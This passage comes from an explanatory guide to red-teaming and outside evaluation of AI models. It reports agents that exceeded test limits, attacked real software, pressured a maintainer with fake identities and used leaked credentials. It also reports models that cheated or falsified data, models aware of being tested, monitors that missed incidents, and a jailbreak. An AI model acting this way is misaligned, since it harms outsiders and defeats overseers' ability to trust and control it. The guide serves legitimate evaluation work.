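|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Emerging capabilities, in time to influence later training | Hard to use, may perform below its potential, and says little about the product's safety |
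| Model with some safeguards, such as refusals | Whether those safeguards work, and what further training has added | Still behaves differently from the product |
| Nearly finished system | Whether filters and other system protections work | May lack the live monitoring and enforcement of the final product |
| Released product | How everything works together, including connected tools | The public is already exposed |

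Before a developer has trained a model to follow instructions, it may fail at a dangerous task simply because it handles requests badly, so a low score at that stage is weak evidence that the finished model will be harmless. Testing a late version with its refusals removed gives a better picture of the model's capabilities.

The pharmacy gives the evaluators the exact system it plans to release and a copy with the output filter switched off, so that they can see how much customers' safety depends on the filter.

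Ahmad and colleagues explain that a programming interface lets testers automate their attempts, while the consumer product shows them what customers will see. The pharmacy provides both and agrees not to change either version during the evaluation without telling the evaluators and giving them more time.

### The depth of access

The EU's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time.

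| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including with refusals and filters removed | Topics covered in training, standing instructions, safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model, adjust how it chooses words, and see word probabilities and filter responses | Also tool settings and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
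| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

Deeper access to a model can help evaluators find dangers they would otherwise miss. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, because 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each piece of text and multiply these to get the probability of the whole answer, even if it never appears in testing. However, the calculation covers only one exact wording, and the evaluator has to know what to look for.

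Retraining a model can reveal abilities hidden by its refusals. White-box access may also help evaluators detect a model that is deliberately underperforming, because its internal activity can contain signs of this that are absent from its answers. However, much of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues say that no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, so its benefit there is plausible but unproven.

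The same access can help a thief or an attacker. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and a list of weaknesses in its filters would be valuable to anyone planning to misuse it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out these dangers in a matrix for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Part of the matrix looks like this:

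| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

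A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Access that allows changes to the model's internals carries the most risk overall. Access that only allows questions is rated high for bypassing safeguards, but a red team is supposed to bypass them, so the danger is in what happens to a successful attack afterwards.

The ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They are also not entirely consistent. The matrix marks stolen credentials as not applicable when evaluators have access to tools and connected systems, but elsewhere the report lists them as a risk of that access. A company should therefore check the cells marked not applicable against its own system.

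In one of RUSI's examples, Meta gave copies of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Evaluators who work through an interface on the developer's servers can run many of the same tests without holding a copy that could leak. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging sessions, screening staff and making accounts expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is within reach for frontier companies today with measures like these.

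The pharmacy can't grant grey-box access to its supplier's model, but it can show the evaluators the chatbot's standing instructions, the filter rules, the medicines database and logs of conversations with invented customers. It shares its internal red team's findings only after the first week, so that the evaluators begin with their own ideas.

### The time

Frontier developers rarely disclose exactly how long outsiders had to test a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that developers and evaluators have published. miclchen used an AI model for the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The last column below compares some of these periods with the EU code's 20 business days, counting only weekdays.

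| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported period | Approximate share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 25% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 75% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 15% |
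| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days | 30% |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's own report, and the GPT-5.5 figure from OpenAI's system card (the safety document it publishes with a model), which dates SecureBio's work to 2–9 April. The list doesn't cover models after GPT-5.5, such as GPT-6 Astra. It also leaves out tests whose length nobody disclosed, so these periods may not be typical.

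External testers can have less time for testing than the period between first access and release. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, but delivered preliminary results on 1 August. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

Evaluators given three weeks or less mostly have to rely on existing tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat those that failed. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. A missing assessment can therefore reflect a tight schedule rather than a lack of concern.

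Investigations after an incident can be given much more time than testing before release, when findings could still prevent harm. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate four security incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, which is longer than any pre-release period in the table.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short schedule, because testers who can see word probabilities need fewer samples to make reliable estimates. Extra documents help less if testers don't have time to read them. The pharmacy allows 20 business days for testing, starting when every tester's account works, and reserves five more for checking repairs.

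### Payment, confidentiality and publication

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or by subsidising their use of the model. Some decline, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. The pharmacy pays a daily rate and owes the final instalment when the report arrives, whatever its conclusions. It pays no bonus per fault, because that would encourage testers to collect minor faults instead of spending days on a serious one.

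Publication is harder to agree on. OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One of the illustrative contract excerpts it has published requires its written approval before any publication but doesn't limit its grounds for refusing. The excerpt also treats everything testers create or discover by using an unreleased model as confidential. Because "unreleased" applies to individual versions, findings about an early version could stay confidential even after a later one is released.

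In another excerpt, most of the restrictions expire after two years, except those on trade secrets. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI's review, so the approval requirement doesn't amount to a general ban. But the published reports can't show whether OpenAI has blocked any others.

A fairer clause would let the company remove secrets, personal data and dangerous details, and correct factual errors, but not change the evaluators' conclusions. At the pharmacy, managers have ten business days to request removals. The evaluators mark where they removed text, and may publish if the deadline passes without a reply. The pharmacy also promises not to sue testers who keep to the agreement.

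### Urgent and dangerous findings

Some findings can't wait for the final report. Hurel and colleagues recommend requiring evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. The pharmacy's evaluators must phone the senior pharmacist within four hours of finding a critical fault. If the fault comes from the underlying model, they must also tell its developer, because other companies' products may have the same fault. The phone number has to reach someone who can act on the report, since a shared inbox may go unread all weekend.

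A finding can be an information hazard, meaning that it could help people cause harm. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak that isn't yet widely known, which could speed up misuse if it became public. They recommend strictly controlling who sees such information and disclosing it responsibly, which normally means giving the company time to fix a flaw before others learn the details.

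The pharmacy's evaluators write a summary that describes each fault and its severity. They keep the exact wording of successful attacks in a separate encrypted file that only the people repairing the system can open. A company could label an embarrassing result "hazardous" to keep it quiet, so the two sides name a toxicologist from another university to settle any dispute.

### Public competitions and bounties

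A public competition opens red-teaming to hundreds of people the company didn't choose. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in which participants tried to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. The UK AI Security Institute and several frontier developers sponsored it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the data and described the findings in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

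*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which participants attacked 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. The competition had two main waves over two weeks, with 37 prohibited behaviours as targets. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't pick the one with the weakest reputation. Participants could test an attack, see how the agent responded and revise the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

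In the competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack AI models, and they succeeded against every model at least once. Some models were far more resistant than others, but the most capable were not always the most secure. Researchers later tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations.

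Given these results, a deployer could run an inexpensive test by asking its supplier to try the attacks that beat the most resistant models. A ranking from the competition is less useful for choosing a model, because some models may behave differently in ordinary use. To make the comparison fairer, the organisers turned off extended reasoning in the models that allowed it, with a few exceptions.

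The competition is now held repeatedly. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the October 2026 edition offered $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about Reflection's own model, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but this assessment is not independent because Reflection helped fund the competition.

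Open recruitment can find skilled people a company would never think to hire. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If participants in a competition find few flaws, the reason may be that too few of them were skilled rather than that the system is secure.

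Public contests also leave out some of the most serious questions. Gray Swan's public platform offers only models with their safeguards on. Its private contests sometimes use models without them, and admit only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements. A public contest is therefore a poor way to find out whether an unprotected model could help build a weapon. Because it gives no prizes for ordinary questions, it is also unlikely to reveal that a chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms when someone asks about a child's dose.

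The rules of a bug bounty should specify which systems people may attack, how payment rises with severity and what happens when two people report the same flaw. After release, the pharmacy could offer a bounty for finding ways to make its chatbot leak customer data. Participants would test a copy of the chatbot that contains invented customer records.

Testing agents also requires precautions against the agents. Gray Swan has outsiders try to break out of its simulated environments and monitors what the agents do there. A human must direct every agent, and the company bans participants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

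### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, a routine cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) affected uninvolved people. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so the test would show what the models could do.

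In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

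The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert on 28 July. But the behaviour had started on Saturday 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because the institute was not monitoring the test as it ran. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led an agent to believe it could solve the task only by exceeding the intended limits. Agents also exceeded those limits in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened.

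RUSI's matrix, published two months earlier, deals mainly with people who abuse or mishandle their access. Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own but largely set them aside. An agreement based only on the matrix could have protected the developers' secrets while leaving the software maintainer exposed.

In October, the institute published a further investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the grounds it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

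Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

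Anthropic has had similar trouble with an outside testing partner. It traces four break-ins, three already disclosed and one found later, to cyber tests built by that partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the partner's test environments were connected to it by mistake. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

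Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames operational security failures as well as the models' behaviour. Partners must now meet the company's requirements before they can run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

By mid-October 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed their agents' break-ins, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the agreement between developer and tester matters even more.

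For any agent that can act outside its own test environment, the agreement should cover at least the following points.

| Subject | What the agreement should require |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Block outside connections by default and check the block before every series of runs. Justify each exception in writing and limit it to named addresses. |
| Scope | List the systems the agent may touch, include the list in its instructions and confirm that it can solve the task within those limits. |
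| Live monitoring | Watch the agent's actions as they happen, stop forbidden ones automatically and keep someone on call for as long as the test runs. |
| Notification | Tell the other party within an hour of discovering an incident, and affected outsiders within a day. Report to authorities where the law requires it. |
| Records and repair | Keep complete logs, remove anything the agent left behind and state who pays for the damage. |

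The time limits are suggestions. The institute told the software platform GitHub about the activity before publishing its report, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and warn the users the agent had contacted. An agreement should name the person responsible for notifying affected platforms and users, because the developer and the tester might each assume that the other is doing it.

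Monitoring needs to cover an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own incidents, those that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably.

Complete logs matter because the first search may miss incidents. Anthropic initially scanned about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth only after realising that the scan had left out a set of runs that also had internet access.

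Testing the pharmacy's chatbot could affect real people. If an evaluator plays a customer who has taken an overdose, the chatbot may hand the conversation to a duty pharmacist, who could call an ambulance or keep a real patient waiting. The test copy of the chatbot therefore sends every handover to the evaluators instead, and the pharmacy checks that this works with a dummy emergency before the first session.

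## Judging what the results show

If the university's evaluators get the pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose once, they have proved that it can happen. If they try 300 times without getting such a recommendation, it could still happen, and they have only put a limit on how easy it is to produce with the methods they used. How informative that limit is depends on the number and quality of their attempts and on whether anything in the test distorted the results.

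### What a clean result rules out

Suppose every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and no attempt affects any other. The probability that 300 attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^300. If p were 1%, this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Any success rate above 1% would therefore produce at least one success at least 95% of the time, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same bound.

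A system with a 1% attack success rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
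| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

After the repairs, the pharmacy's red team repeated each failed conversation 20 times. Even if all 20 answers are correct, the failure rate could be as high as 14%, so if 500 parents a month asked that kind of question, as many as 70 could get a wrong answer. The web form that now requires a unit of weight is a more reliable repair, because it doesn't depend on how the model answers.

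Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research found the model falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A test of 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of finding no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so ten runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

### Why attackers can beat the arithmetic

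Real attackers' attempts are rarely independent. An attacker whose request fails can read the refusal, guess what triggered it and change the next request. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or share it, and the success rate may jump from 1% to nearly 100%. If testers stop shortly before finding such an attack, they will report a misleadingly low success rate.

The attempts in a test may not be independent either. Suppose a team's 300 prompts consist of 30 ideas, each reworded ten times. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of an idea, the team has in effect tried only 30 attacks, and the upper bound is closer to 10% than 1%.

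Testing can also overstate the risk if it leaves out a product's defences. A company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may stop an attacker long before the hundredth attempt. If a report makes a claim about the whole product, the test should include those suspensions.

OpenAI tests for jailbreaks in two ways. One uses a fixed set of attacks. The other uses automated attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a stated number of attempts. The fixed set is easier to repeat, but it favours new models in comparisons because OpenAI generated its prompts to defeat older ones. The company acknowledges that this explains the older models' lower scores. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, to check that the new model had not merely learned to resist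 familiar attacks.

Even a success rate over repeated attempts doesn't show how often attackers would succeed with more attempts, or which behaviours are most vulnerable. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance that prompt injection would succeed at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged across the prohibited behaviours. If every behaviour were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, Astra's 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. But if the attacks always worked for 8.5% of behaviours and never for the rest, the rate would still be 8.5% after 100 attempts. A buyer should ask for the rate at several numbers of attempts, to see whether it levels off, and for a breakdown by behaviour.

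A clean result may also not hold in a slightly different situation. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test software. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra did attack outside software projects in a UK AI Security Institute simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

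Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute does not know how much this affected these results. Even so, nobody could have predicted the 60 attacks from OpenAI's result of zero. OpenAI later added a warning to its report that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model will respect every limit elsewhere.

### How effort changes the findings

Testers often limit how much computing an agent can use by capping its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In its May 2026 guidance for evaluators, OpenAI cites a UK cyber range test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so even that score was a lower bound on what the models could do.

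The AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Later gains therefore require many more tokens than early ones. The institute cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, although it ran enough to show that they rise with the budget.

A low token limit distorts results most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs increases with the time a skilled person would take. About 8% of the tasks in the institute's main cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could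 complete the attack with more tokens.

The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The institute's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. With a cap of 50 million, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, and the best models' 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

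The AI Security Institute used a low cap to keep the comparison between models consistent, and because without the cap the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a time horizon from its existing tasks. A capped score can therefore help rank models, even though it is a poor guide to the worst a model could do.

Extra computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. The institute suggests that a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The pharmacy's evaluators would probably learn more from new kinds of question than from giving the chatbot longer to think.

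Results also depend on the harness. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session and kept the details relevant to the task. OpenAI therefore recommends using the strongest credible setup to measure what a model can do, and a shared setup to compare models. It asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum because customers use Codex, but an attacker may build a better harness.

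The result of a safeguard test can depend on how much expert effort goes into it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the UK institute's experts spent six hours developing their universal jailbreak, which drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query in the test. They also built software to make the attack work more reliably over long interactions. Testers with an hour and no custom software could have missed the jailbreak and truthfully reported that the safeguards blocked everything they tried.

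OpenAI also warns that giving testers too large a budget can exaggerate a danger. The cost of a successful attack helps show whether the attack is realistic. Suppose an attack on the insurance company's claims agent works only once in 200 attempts (0.5%), and each attempt costs $2. A success then costs $400 on average, which would still be worth paying to obtain a fraudulent $5,000 payment, but not to play a prank.

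When a model is tested only a few times, it can appear to have improved by chance. The Decoder reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the UK institute's cyber ranges in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier checkpoint. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on a second range suggests that it was better, but the results from the first range alone are weak evidence.

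### When the test measures the wrong thing

A test with a large budget and many attempts can still give a misleading score. Contamination means the model has already seen the answers in training or can look them up during the test. Reward hacking, often called cheating, means the model earns credit through a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. The effect of these and other distortions depends on what the test is for.

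| Problem | Effect on a capability score | Effect on a test of safeguards or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Too low | None if the request was harmful, since refusing is the right response |
| Broken tasks or faulty grading | Usually too low, but too high if a task leaks its answer | Too good or too bad, depending on the fault |
| Contamination | Too high | Too good if the developer trained the model on the same attacks |
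| Reward hacking | Too high | May itself be the misbehaviour the test is looking for |
| Awareness of being tested | Too low if the model holds back | Too good if the model behaves better than usual |

Frequent refusals limited SecureBio's analysis of GPT-5.5 on a set of multi-step biological tasks. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio found that the model performed about as well as released frontier models. On another biological test, OpenAI reported both the original score and the score the model would have received if every refusal had counted as a correct answer. The second score is deliberately generous, so if it is still below the level of concern, answering the refused questions could not have raised the model's score to that level.

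Faulty grading can make a safeguard look worse than it is. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, but when OpenAI read the responses, it found that the grader had marked down translations of hateful text, which the company's policies allow.

A broken task can also provoke new behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept looking for another way to succeed, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. This did no damage but set off a security alert. A score of zero would not have measured the model's hacking ability, and would have left out the most important thing the model did.

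Contamination is a growing problem now that agents can browse the internet. CAISI searched its old test records and found models that had looked up walkthroughs and answers for hacking challenges online. Using private, newly written tasks reduces this risk, as does blocking internet access when the task does not need it.

Cheating by a model can substantially change a headline result. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that METR expects a model to complete half the time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating, according to OpenAI's guidance.

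How METR counted cheating mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Even the lowest estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

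Evaluators usually count every cheating attempt as a failure, but this can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have completed the task legitimately. In a red-team exercise, how the model cheated can matter more than its score. An agent that steals the answer from a protected server has shown that it can break into a server and may do so to complete a task.

Attempts to cheat are common. The Decoder reports that in a study by the UK's AISI, rates ranged from 7.8% of cyber runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The true rates could be higher, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models did not reliably reveal cheating, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore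 also manually reviews the records of its published capability tests. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. A report that gives a high score for an agent without describing a similar review deserves little trust.

### When the model knows it is being tested

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag (deliberately underperform). It let the model learn that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. On one task, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of questions correctly, which looks reassuring.

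But in 52% of the samples from that task, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in an alignment test. The rate was 0% in the comparison version without the incentive to underperform. The high score therefore shows that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in that test, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it believed the consequences were real.

The problem persisted in newer models. At the same reasoning setting, Apollo found signs of awareness of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists awareness of being tested among the subjects it assessed in Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026.

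Testers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested explains a good result by removing the affected cases and comparing again. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with Astra and Sol. An automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. When OpenAI left out cases in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%, so awareness that the models wrote down does not seem to explain the improvement.

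A model's awareness of being tested is much harder to rule out when the model does not write it down. Apollo, in comments on GPT-5.6 Sol quoted by Forkast, cautioned that a model which mentions tests less often may be less aware of them or may only be showing it less. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. For an agent with powerful tools, the buyer should therefore look for tests that closely resemble real work and monitoring after release, as well as a low rate of stated awareness.

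### How to read a red-team report

A reader can start by rewriting the report's main finding to include the test conditions. "The safeguards are robust" might become "three testers with ordinary accounts found no jailbreak in the March version in 40 hours". If the report lacks the details needed to do this, the finding is too vague to support a release decision.

Readers can identify the conditions by asking seven questions. The table applies these questions to the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, using OpenAI's system card and additional details from its guidance.

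| Question | What the account says | What it means for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| What claim did the test address? | Whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attempt to get harmful cyber help | The result does not measure how often ordinary users would meet a failure |
| Which version did the testers use? | A version from before release, whose safeguards OpenAI then updated several times | The result applies directly only to the version the institute attacked |
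| Which safeguards were on? | Cyber safeguards, though the account does not list the exact settings | The reader can't tell whether account suspensions would have interrupted the attack |
| What attacker did the test assume? | Experts with custom software | The result is relevant to skilled attackers but may overstate what a casual user could do |
| What was the budget? | Six hours of expert work to develop the jailbreak | The attack was within reach of a small, skilled team |
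| What validity checks did the testers make? | The jailbreak worked on every malicious query supplied, but the account does not describe the grading | The failure is clear, but the practical value of the answers is not |
| What would make the result out of date? | OpenAI changed the safeguards, and a configuration problem stopped the institute from verifying the final version | The result was partly out of date when OpenAI published it |

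The test proves that the version the institute attacked had a serious flaw. OpenAI's updates may have stopped the same attack from working on the released product, but the institute could not confirm this, so a reader should treat the repair as unverified.

OpenAI says in the system card that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak found in separate external red-team campaigns. This is somewhat reassuring, but blocking attacks the company has already seen is easier than resisting new ones. Stronger evidence would come from giving the same experts the final configuration and at least another six hours, with freedom to change their methods. Even if they then failed, that would show only that this team could not break the configuration with that amount of effort.

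The jailbreak's consequences depend on how a company uses the model. If GPT-5.5 only summarises security reports for trusted staff, the jailbreak adds little to the risk, because those staff have little reason to use it and the system can't act on the answers. If the company offers the public an agent that can write and run code, the jailbreak is directly relevant. That company should ask OpenAI whether anyone has repeated the attack on the current configuration, and how long experts then spent looking for another jailbreak. Until it gets an answer, it should assume a skilled attacker can get past the safeguards, and restrict what the agent can access.

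## What outside review adds to accountability

The UK institute that found the jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards could report the flaw, but it couldn't delay the release until it had checked the repair. A company that asks OpenAI whether anyone has repeated the attack has slightly less power, because it usually can't insist on an answer.

A company is accountable for red-teaming results when someone outside it can learn what the testers found, a named person inside it must respond, and ignoring the finding has a consequence, such as a blocked release, a fine or a lost contract. If one of these is missing, the company can carry on much as if nobody had tested the system.

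| What accountability needs | What red teaming supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside can learn what testers found | The finding and the evidence for it | A right to publish or a duty to disclose |
| A named person must respond | At most, somebody to receive the report | Authority over the release, and a deadline |
| Ignoring the finding has a consequence | Nothing | A release rule, a contract, a regulator or a court |

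The pharmacy's internal exercise has a firm rule that an open critical problem always blocks the release. But customers never hear about the problem, so they can't tell whether managers followed the rule. By contrast, an uninvited researcher may be free to publish findings that nobody at the company is obliged to answer.

### When red teaming becomes theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that red-teaming was coming close to "security theatre", meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They accept that companies may use the method well internally, but they object to public claims that offer loosely defined "red-teaming" as the answer to every worry about a model. The 2023 US executive order, for example, mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should take part besides the developers, what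 resources they needed or how to report the results.

The researchers compared six published exercises: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of two versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. The targets ranged from a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, to anything "harmful". The testers were hand-picked specialists in some cases and crowdworkers, conference visitors or language models in others.

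Disclosure varied just as much. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour testers found, and only Ganguli and colleagues released a full set of attacks. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what the experts cost. Without such details, an outsider can't tell a month of expert attacks from an afternoon of casual testing.

Feffer and colleagues therefore drew up a bank of questions for future exercises. The main ones, condensed, are:

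- Before the test: Which version is the team testing, and with which safeguards? What danger is it looking for, and how much risk is acceptable? Who is on the team, who is missing, and what does each member stand to gain? What would count as success?
- During the test: How much time, computing power and access do the testers have, and would a real attacker have as much? What instructions and tools do they get?
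- After the test: Who will see the report, when, and why is anyone withholding details? What did the exercise cost? Who must make the fixes, and how will somebody check that they work?

Six cases from news stories and public reports aren't a representative sample, and the researchers acknowledge that companies may do more than they disclose. Some reporting has improved. OpenAI answered several, but not all, of these questions in its account of the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5.

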